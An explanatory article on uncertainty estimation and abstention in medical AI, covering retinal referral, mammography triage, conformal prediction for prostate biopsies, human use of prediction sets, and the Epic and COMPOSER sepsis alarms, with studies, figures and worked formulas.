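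| Share referred | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, India | AUC, US | AUC, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% | 86.8% | 0.914 | 0.940 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 88.1% | 0.953 | 0.874 |
| 70% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 0.974 | 0.653 |

Referral worked well on the American photographs but hardly helped on the Indian ones. Per 1,000 Indian photographs, the network would make 132 errors without referral. If doctors took the 700 most uncertain, about 35 errors would remain among the other 300, compared with about 40 if the 700 were chosen at random. The AUC on the remaining photographs fell to 0.653, so even where the network was most confident, it ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones only a little better than chance. Before any referral, however, its AUC was higher in India than in the United States, so a hospital in India that checked only this figure would have concluded that the network worked well on its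 patients.

Mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own bell curve, did much better. Its accuracy on the Indian photographs rose from 84.1% to 92.7% when 70% were referred to doctors. But its AUC on American photographs was among the lowest of the twelve methods, so a developer with only American data would probably have rejected it. It also failed when the networks trained without any severe cases and then had to detect them, missing some while reporting low uncertainty. On that task, Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy on the severe cases once about half of them were referred to doctors.

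Larger pretrained models have not removed the problem. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) compared models pretrained on large image collections, using retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Models that started out poorly calibrated generally remained worse calibrated than the others after temperature scaling. Better calibration did not make prediction sets smaller, and a model pretrained on retinal images still produced fairly large ones.

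Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026), in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, applied pretrained models to tissue slides from two commercial patient databases. The image models identified where a biopsy came from with an AUC above 0.9 in breast cancer, but no higher than 0.65 in lung cancer. On average, the prediction sets contained the correct label 90% to 93% of the time, against a target of 90%. But the team calibrated the sets on patients from the same databases, so the result does not show that they would meet the target at another hospital. In the lung biopsy task, only 1.4% of the sets contained a single label, so nearly every case would still need a doctor.

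One partial remedy is a separate check for unfamiliar images. Leibig and colleagues tested their retinal networks on everyday photographs and found that dropout uncertainty did not cleanly separate these from the competition's eye photographs. A second network, trained to reconstruct the first one's internal features, separated the two much better because its reconstructions were poor for everyday photographs. However, it barely distinguished the two retinal collections, so it might also miss a change of camera.

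### Breast screening by suspicion score

Developers have also divided the work between AI and doctors in breast screening, where two radiologists often read every mammogram. Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI model's reading and when to defer to clinicians. In simulations on a large set of past British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by an estimated 66%.

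The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), tested a related approach in routine screening. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI software. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal and left those in the middle untagged. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious region.

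This rule uses a risk score instead of an uncertainty estimate. If the network missed a tumour on an image from an unfamiliar scanner and gave it a very low score, the software would tag the examination as normal. This is a practical danger. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI alongside routine work at 12 British sites, they found a distribution shift that required new thresholds.

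Radiologists in PRAIM nevertheless found 17.6% more cancers with AI support (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), or 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI support and 38.3 without it, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more women. The alert led to 204 cancer diagnoses. However, radiologists chose when to use the software, so their choices may explain some of the difference in detection despite the adjustment.

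Radiologists still read every examination, including the 59% of the AI group's examinations that the software had tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the others, so skipping the tagged examinations would have saved about 46% of their reading time. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

Doctors would then not have reviewed the machine's confident errors. Among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where they could not see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Radiologists may have looked less carefully at examinations they could see were tagged, but the counts are small and the groups were not randomised.

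Neither count includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Some of these appear before the next screening, but studies of AI in breast screening have rarely reported such cases, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Early Breast Cancer Detection* (2026). If radiologists stopped reading tagged examinations, they would also no longer see the errors they now catch, unless they kept reading a random sample.

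## Prostate biopsies graded with a fixed error rate

A referral curve shows how a network's errors fall as doctors take over more cases, but the hospital still has to decide how many cases to refer. With conformal prediction, the hospital chooses an error rate instead, and the method uses labelled examples to determine which cases need a doctor.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested this on prostate biopsies, thin cores of tissue that a pathologist examines for cancer. The pathologist grades any cancer from 1 to 5, with higher grades for more aggressive disease. The team scanned 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men in a Stockholm screening trial, trained their networks on 6,951 of them and held back 837 for conformal prediction. They then tested the system on 3,059 other biopsies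 from 676 men.

The main test used 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data. Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors: it missed 10 cancers and classified 4 benign biopsies as cancer. With conformal prediction set to 99.9% confidence, it gave a single answer for 619 biopsies, and its only error among these was a missed cancer. For the other 175 (22%), it answered "benign or cancer", which leaves the decision to a pathologist.

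Olsson and colleagues cite a 2% error rate for pathologists, which would mean three or four errors on the 175 flagged biopsies. The total would then fall from 14 errors to four or five, though it might fall less if the flagged biopsies are harder than average.

### From scores to prediction sets

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Split the labelled cases into two parts. Train the network on the first part and set the second aside.
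2. Give each held-out case a score for how badly the network's output fits the true label. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to that label. If the network gave the true label 90%, the score is 0.10.
3. Choose an error rate α. With n held-out cases, sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the cutoff, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one. The prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

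With 99 held-out cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives a biopsy a 97% probability of being benign, the set contains only "benign". If it gives 70% to benign and 30% to cancer, the set contains both.

A set can also be empty. With a cutoff of 0.60, a label needs a probability of at least 40%. If the network gives the five cancer grades probabilities of 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the set contains none of them.

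### Why the coverage holds

The sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, however good or bad the network is. The proof needs only one assumption, called exchangeability, that the 99 held-out cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This holds if all 100 are drawn at random from the same population of patients.

The network did not train on any of the 100 cases, so their true-label scores are exchangeable, like the cases themselves. If no two scores tie, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 100th. The cutoff is the 90th smallest held-out score, so the new score exceeds it exactly when at least 90 held-out scores are smaller, which means a rank of 91st or higher. The true label enters the set at any of the other 90 ranks, so it does so with a probability of 90/100.

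In general, the coverage is k/(n + 1) if there are no ties, and ties can only raise it. This fraction is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 cases, these bounds are 90% and 91%, and the coverage is exactly 90% because k needed no rounding. With 100 cases, k rounds up from 90.9 to 91, and the coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%.

A poor network needs larger sets to meet the guarantee. If its probabilities contain no information about the disease, most sets must include both "benign" and "cancer".

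Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by adding the new case to the data with each possible label in turn, retraining the network each time, and checking whether the label fits. This takes far more computation and does not always produce smaller prediction sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that when data are scarce, retraining can fit the network to a wrong label so easily that the set includes that label.

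### How many held-out cases a guarantee needs

An error rate of 10% requires at least 9 held-out cases, and 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, k would be larger than n, and the prediction set would have to contain every label.

Olsson and colleagues set separate cutoffs for benign and cancerous biopsies, using 471 and 366 held-out cases. These are too few for the standard rule at 99.9% confidence, which would have put both labels in every prediction set. The rule they describe keeps a label only if more than 0.1% of the held-out cases with that label have more extreme scores. With so few cases, it excludes a label only when the label's score is more extreme than all of theirs. This happens to the true label with probability 1 in 472 for benign biopsies and 1 in 367 for cancerous ones, so the provable error rates are about 0.21% and 0.27%, two to three times the stated 0.1%. One error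 in 794 biopsies is consistent with all of these rates.

The 837 held-out biopsies also came from only 123 men. Biopsies from the same man tend to resemble each other, so they are not fully exchangeable with a biopsy from a new man. This makes even the corrected rates approximate.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the held-out samples that a hospital might have drawn, so a hospital with a small sample may get noticeably lower coverage. With 99 cases, the standard deviation of the true coverage between samples is 3 percentage points, and about 6% of hospitals would fall below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for any sample size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few cases.

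Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, give a stronger guarantee. The user chooses a second probability δ, and the true coverage then falls short of its target in less than a share δ of samples. To achieve this, they let the cutoff exclude the true labels of at most k held-out cases, where k is the largest number for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ

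The sum is the probability of k or fewer errors among n cases if the true error rate is α. With n = 99, α = 10% and δ = 5%, k is 4, so the cutoff moves from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. Average coverage rises to 95%, and the sets become larger.

Strong guarantees about severe disease can require more cases than anyone has collected. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested whether the error rate on severe cases stayed below a limit in three medical imaging settings. The evidence was sufficient in two settings at a limit of 5% and in none at 1%. At the 1% limit, there were too few severe cases even if no errors had occurred.

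### Intervals for measurements

For a numerical outcome such as a tumour's diameter, the score can be the absolute difference between the prediction and the true value. If the 90th smallest of 99 such errors is 6 mm, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 6 mm, so a prediction of 22 mm gets an interval of 16 to 28 mm. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses the same score to put ranges around a language model's ratings of text.

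These intervals have the same width for a sharp scan as for a blurred one. Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the width vary. The network learns to output two bounds, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the diameter. For the lower bound, the training loss is 0.95 per millimetre of error when the tumour is smaller than the bound and 0.05 when it is larger. The average loss is lowest when 5% of tumours fall below the bound. The upper bound swaps these weights.

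The network's bounds may still cover too few new cases, so the method corrects them with the held-out cases. If the bounds are L and U and the true value is y, the score is

s = max(L − y, y − U)

The score is positive when the true value lies outside the bounds and negative when it lies inside. With bounds of 19 and 25 mm, a 27 mm tumour scores 2 and a 22 mm tumour scores −3. The cutoff is again the 90th smallest of 99 scores, and the method moves both bounds outwards by that amount. A cutoff of 1.5 mm changes a sharp scan's bounds from 19 and 25 mm to 17.5 and 26.5 mm, and a blurred scan's bounds from 14 and 32 mm to 12.5 and 33.5 mm. If the original bounds were too wide, the cutoff is negative and the intervals shrink. The earlier proof still applies because it works for any score.

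### An average over patients

The 90% coverage guarantee applies only on average, so it would still hold if coverage were 92% for nine tenths of patients and 72% for the rest.

Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, looked for such gaps in a network that identifies the organ in a CT image. A standard conformal method, tuned to keep label sets small, covered 93% of 17,778 test images against a target of 90%. Because the network was already 93% accurate, the method could meet the target by giving single labels for almost every image. It gave more than one label for only 10 images, and 4 of those sets missed the correct organ. Ten images are too few to estimate a coverage rate, but sets with several labels are supposed to mark doubtful cases, and this method produced almost none. When the researchers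 tuned it to even out coverage across set sizes instead, it gave several labels for 1,244 images and covered at least 94% at every set size, while the average set grew by only 9%.

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each individual patient. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2013 proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. The reasoning resembles Barber's for individual risks. Suppose one man's biopsy differs at least slightly from all others. Biopsies almost identical to his might always be benign, or they might always be cancerous. Such biopsies are so rare that the held-out cases almost certainly include none, so the data look the same either way and the method must treat him the same way. To guarantee 90% coverage in both situations, it must include each label, "benign" and "cancer", at least 90% of the time. His set therefore contains both labels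 at least 80% of the time, however clear his biopsy looks. For a numerical outcome, the same argument leads to intervals of infinite average length.

To get coverage within groups chosen in advance, the hospital can sort the held-out cases by group, calculate a separate cutoff for each, and apply the cutoff for the new patient's group. The proof then holds within each group if each has enough held-out cases.

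The groups can also be the labels, as in Olsson and colleagues' study. To decide whether "cancer" belongs in the set, the method compares the new biopsy only with held-out cancers. Without this restriction, if 5% of biopsies were cancerous, a method could miss every cancer and still have 95% coverage overall.

For grading, the team used a confidence level of 67% as well as a stricter 80%. They chose 67% because pathologists often disagree about grades, and an expert panel had defined a consensus as agreement by two thirds. The table gives the results for the 354 cancerous biopsies in the main test.

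| Method | One grade, correct | Several grades, including the correct one | No grade | Correct grade left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 237 | – | – | 117 |
| 67% confidence | 174 | 72 | 10 | 98 |
| 80% confidence | 132 | 153 | 7 | 62 |
| 85% for grade 1, 67% for the rest | 168 | 110 | 6 | 70 |

At 67% confidence, the sets missed the correct grade for 31% of biopsies (108, counting empty sets as errors), within the permitted 33%. On its own, the system had misgraded 15% of grade 1 cancers and 61% of grade 3 cancers. Separate cutoffs lowered the error rate for grade 3 to 23% but raised it for grade 1 to 28%, so the team also tried a higher confidence level for grade 1. Grade 3 improved because its sets more often contained several grades, which happened for 55% of grade 3 cancers but only 2% of grade 1 cancers.

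A longer list can accurately reflect disagreement among experts. For 87 other biopsies that 23 pathologists had graded independently, the 67% prediction sets contained 65% of the pathologists' individual grades, and the 80% sets contained 83%. Conformal sets do not always match expert opinion this well. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared them with several experts' labels for images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

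### New scanners and rare tissue

The proof's first step assumes that the held-out biopsies and the new one are exchangeable, which is not true under distribution shift. For example, if the held-out biopsies come from one scanner and the new one from another, the new score may rank near the top far more than 10% of the time.

Olsson and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 449 biopsies on two makes. When the system was trained and calibrated on images from one make, its prediction sets were valid for that make. On images from the other, the error rate was higher than permitted at every confidence level. The error-rate guarantee also failed on 330 biopsies from another Stockholm laboratory and 1,220 from a Norwegian hospital.

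A statistical test on the scores can detect such a shift. It needed 49 biopsies for the new scanner and only 10 to 12 for the new laboratories. A hospital can restore the guarantee without retraining the network by calculating a new cutoff from its own labelled biopsies, but the prediction sets may be large if the network performs badly on the new images.

The team also collected 179 biopsies with rare tissue types, including benign growths that look like cancer. The system alone made errors on 44 (25%). With conformal prediction at 99.9% confidence, it made 3 errors and flagged 143 biopsies (80%), including all but 2 of the 108 benign ones.

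This is much safer than the system alone, but the guarantee does not explain the improvement, since the 1.7% error rate is far above the stated 0.1%. The method worked because the network happened to give less extreme probabilities for unfamiliar tissue, which networks do not always do.

The rare biopsies also show that the error rate across all sets can be lower than the error rate of the single answers a pathologist would rely on. A set that contains both "benign" and "cancer" is always correct, so all the errors fall on the other sets. Only 36 of the rare biopsies got a single answer, and 3 of those answers, or 8%, were wrong. The two error rates can differ even without distribution shift. If the permitted error rate is 10% and half of the sets contain both labels, up to 20% of the single answers can be wrong. A hospital that wants to act on single answers should measure their error rate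 separately.

### What people do with prediction sets

Most prediction sets with several labels go to a person, who has to choose one. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), which studied skin images among other things, used interviews with clinicians to identify two uses for these sets, ruling a disease in and ruling it out. A set that lists three harmless skin conditions, for example, rules out cancer without settling the diagnosis.

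*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether showing people conformal sets makes them more accurate. The participants, who were members of the public rather than clinicians, named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the three-label lists. The conformal sets varied in size and averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

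People who saw conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people who saw three labels. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. When the team used a method that produced larger sets with the same coverage target, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

However, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, so people with the model's help did worse than the model alone. The same was true for classifying names, but not for recognising objects. The trial also had no group that saw the model's top answer with a calibrated probability, so it does not show that sets are the best way to present uncertainty.

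A doctor who knows the probability of disease can compare the expected losses of treating and waiting. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined, because the set does not give the probability of each label. Sets designed for coverage may also differ from those that help people most. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) found in simulations with modelled experts that sets chosen to maximise the experts' accuracy consistently did better than conformal ones.

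*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up trial that tested whether the benefit is shared fairly. The 600 participants were members of the public, again not clinicians. They identified people's occupations from photographs or biographies, or emotions from recordings of actors. Some saw ordinary conformal sets. Others saw sets with a separate cutoff for each group of people pictured, described or recorded, which made coverage roughly equal across the groups. The table compares their odds of a correct answer with those of participants without help, so a ratio of 1.34 means 34% higher odds.

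| Task | People being classified | Ordinary sets | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Occupation from biography | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Emotion from recording | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

In the photograph task, ordinary sets widened the accuracy gap between age groups because they helped more with photographs of younger people, whom the model already classified best. Equalizing coverage increased the difference in benefit between groups on all three tasks. Raising coverage for a group that the model classifies poorly requires adding labels to the sets, as with grade 3 cancers, and larger sets are less helpful. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average set size between age groups rose from 0.75 labels to 3.16. The estimates for some groups were imprecise,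 and the apparent harm for older people could be due to chance, but the pattern was consistent across the tasks.

Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing set sizes instead of coverage. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a language model in place of the human participants. This advice needs caution in cancer diagnosis, because keeping the sets short for a difficult group leaves out the true label more often, and a missed cancer may do more harm than a longer list. A hospital would do better to measure its doctors' accuracy for each group with each kind of set.

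Other experiments have tested different ways of telling people how reliable a system is. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) bases recommendations for physicians on a study of 272 participants, evidently the same experiment reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). The participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians. They guessed whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, with advice from a model that classified 32 of them correctly.

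Participants without the model got 78.0% right. Seeing its answers raised this to 79.0%, and also being told that it was 80% accurate overall raised it to 79.6%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Participants who also saw the model's confidence in each answer got 82.5% right, and those who saw its accuracy on similar people got 81.5%. Both groups did significantly better than people without the model.

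In the 2025 results, when the model was wrong but confident, people who saw either kind of reliability information followed the wrong advice more often than people who saw only the answer. When the model was wrong and the information signalled doubt, they followed it less often. The difference between the two kinds of information was not significant. These results do not support the 2026 article's claim that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the model was wrong but confident.

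Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, found that showing people calibrated uncertainty was not enough by itself, but that they adjusted their reliance better when they saw it as a frequency, such as 8 cases in 10. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports, from an experiment with 300 participants, that people's own probability estimates became better calibrated after they practised with an overly cautious model.

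A study of AI advice on chest X-rays did include physicians, although it tested explanations instead of prediction sets. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, when the explanation pointed to features of the image, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with correct advice and 23.6% with incorrect advice. If pathologists rely on AI as heavily, they may not notice when it gives a single answer that is wrong, even if they read every biopsy themselves.

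## Sepsis alarms that can decline to answer

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software that recalculates each patient's risk throughout the day and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. A flagged biopsy can wait until a pathologist has time, but a sepsis alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is treating someone else. If most alerts are false, staff learn to ignore them.

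### An alarm that always gave a score

Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model was a penalized logistic regression, not a neural network. It multiplied each item in a patient's record by a fitted weight, added up the results and converted the total into a risk score. The penalty kept the weights small, so the model relied less on coincidences in the data used to build it. It gave every patient a score, however unusual or incomplete the record.

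*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model, at the usual threshold, had a sensitivity of 33% (the share of septic patients it flagged) and a positive predictive value of 12% (the share of alerts that were correct). For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would give 33 correct alerts, miss 67 patients and raise about 240 false alarms. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the dispute was about how to define sepsis. One of the researchers objects in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone.

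Ostermayer and colleagues then checked the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Over the whole hospital stay, it flagged about 41% of patients with sepsis, and 31% of its alerts were correct. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, these figures fell to 14.7% and 7.6%. Half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun.

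*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults that suggests why the warnings came so late. When the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was responding to tests and treatments that doctors order once they already think a patient may have sepsis.

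### How COMPOSER decides whether to answer

COMPOSER, a deep network developed at the University of California San Diego, can label a patient "indeterminate" instead of giving a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes its three modules. Each hour, the modules process 40 items from the patient's record, such as heart rate, temperature and laboratory results.

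The first module reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each one by

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α²δ/24)))

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the network learns for each variable. A new measurement has a weight of 1. After a day, the weight is 0.54 if α is 1 and 0.04 if α is 2. Because the inputs are scaled so that the average patient has a value of 0, a low weight moves an old result towards the average. The developers wanted the network to allow for stale data without learning that frequent testing means a sick patient, a shortcut much like the one that made the Epic model look accurate. A further layer compresses the results into 40 numbers.

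The second module compares these numbers with two stored collections of examples from the training data, one septic and one non-septic:

1. Measure how closely the new patient resembles each example in a collection, using the angle between their lists of numbers. Add up the similarities and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means a stranger patient.
2. Calculate the same score for every stored example.
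3. Find the share of stored examples that are at least as strange as the new patient. This share is the p-value.
4. Repeat with the other collection. If the p-value is above 5% for at least one of them, pass the patient to the third module. Otherwise, label the patient "indeterminate".

The third module is a small network that turns the 40 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. A patient who is more unusual than 97% of the septic examples but only 90% of the non-septic ones has p-values of 3% and 10%, and so receives a risk score.

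This test uses the same ranking idea as the prostate prediction sets, but it checks whether the patient resembles the stored examples, not which diagnosis fits. A patient who closely resembles both collections still gets a score, whereas the biopsy system would have returned "benign or cancer". In the 2021 tests, between 14% and 25% of patient-hours were indeterminate, so the 5% is not the share of indeterminate results. The conformal proof requires stored and new cases to be exchangeable, but the developers selected stored examples by how complete their data were and how well the network predicted them. Ordinary patients have gaps in their records, so they will fail the test more often.

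### Fewer false alarms in past records

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 intensive care and emergency department patients from the UC San Diego and Emory health systems. Its AUC was between 0.925 and 0.953. Across more than 6 million patient-hours, it labelled about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours indeterminate. The developers had chosen the stored examples to favour sensitivity, because missing sepsis is worse than a false alarm. In the median patient group, COMPOSER labelled every septic hour indeterminate for only 1.1% of septic patients.

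In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. The plain network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements, so abstention may not explain the whole reduction.

The positive predictive values were almost the same, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network. Because the plain network raised seven times as many false alarms, it would have needed more than six times as many correct alarms to reach 23.0%. That would exceed the number of septic hours in the data, so the false alarm figures and the predictive values must be based on different counts of alarms. The share of alerts that a nurse would find correct may hardly have improved.

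The San Diego hospitals were already running Epic's first model, which allowed a direct comparison on patients from August 2019 to February 2020.

| Measure | COMPOSER, intensive care | Epic, intensive care | COMPOSER, emergency | Epic, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.029 | 0.132 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Positive predictive value | 35.5% | 31.2% | 20.8% | 35.9% |
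| Median hours before doctors suspected infection | 8.4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

COMPOSER had a large advantage in intensive care. In the emergency departments, where it later went live, it raised about as many false alarms as Epic's model, and a smaller share of its alerts were correct. But it missed fewer cases of sepsis there and gave earlier warnings.

### Deaths before and after the alarm

UC San Diego Health switched on COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's score passed the threshold, the nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 23 months before the launch and 1,152 from the five months after it.

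The alarm placed little burden on nurses, producing 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and closed only 5.9% without a response.

After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. To estimate what the rate would have been without it, the team fitted a statistical model to data from the months before, allowing for season, patients' age and illness, and how busy the departments were. The model predicted 11.4%, with a 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 fewer deaths. Staff also completed the recommended early tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

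More than half of the 1.9 points comes from the statistical model's prediction that mortality would have risen without the alarm. Actual mortality fell only 0.8 points from 10.3% before the launch, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The predicted rise is plausible because the five months were mostly in winter, when more patients with sepsis die, but there was no comparison group to confirm it.

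The effect also seems large for the number of septic patients the alerts would have identified. In the earlier validation, about 20% of emergency alerts were correct. At that rate, the five months of alerts would have identified about 225 patients with sepsis. Preventing 22 deaths would mean saving one in ten of these patients, close to the share of all septic patients expected to die. Perhaps more of the live alerts were correct, or the flagged patients were unusually ill. The launch may also have helped patients without an alert, because it followed months of staff training and, as Boussina and colleagues suggest, made staff more aware of sepsis.

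Nobody assigned patients or hospitals to the alarm at random, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The team did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Four of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools of this kind, according to UC San Diego Health's *Study: AI surveillance tool successfully helps to predict sepsis, saves lives*. No department used a version of COMPOSER without abstention, so the study cannot show how much abstention contributed.

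UC San Diego Health has since extended COMPOSER to inpatient units, but no randomized trial of the alarm appears to have followed. A clinical study that UC San Diego Health (2026) announced in June tested a different use of AI, which was to give emergency staff feedback on the quality of their sepsis care.

There is randomized evidence for other alarms. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning in the records system, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Over the following four weeks, patients also spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, instead of 22.5. This appears to be the trial of Epic's score that Boussina and colleagues mention. If so, an alarm that never abstains and does poorly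 in validations can still help patients when a particular person has to act on it.

### Epic's second version at four health systems

Epic released a new model in 2022, built from many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version. Few hospitals could build their own alternative. In *COMPOSER-LLM*, an article about a later version of COMPOSER, its developers say the original COMPOSER had more than $10 million in public funding over five years.

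*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had adjusted it. The new version did better than the first at all four. It also kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the team counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. The table shows how much the results varied with each system's threshold set to flag 60% of patients with sepsis.

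| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or flood its staff with alerts, and a doctor who changed hospitals would have to relearn what a score means.

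The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston. They found 6 false alarms for every correct one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they counted every prediction, which is closer to what staff would experience.

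Hospitals often mute an alarm for hours after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUC across predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. COMPOSER's live version also pauses for 8 to 12 hours after a nurse responds, so it could have the same problem.

A nurse who has checked 20 false alerts in a row has good reason to respond more slowly to the next one. In Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024), a co-author of the COMPOSER outcome study warns that false alarms erode trust until staff may ignore true ones. If staff ignore true alarms, the system's measured sensitivity no longer indicates how many patients it helps.

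### What abstention would fix

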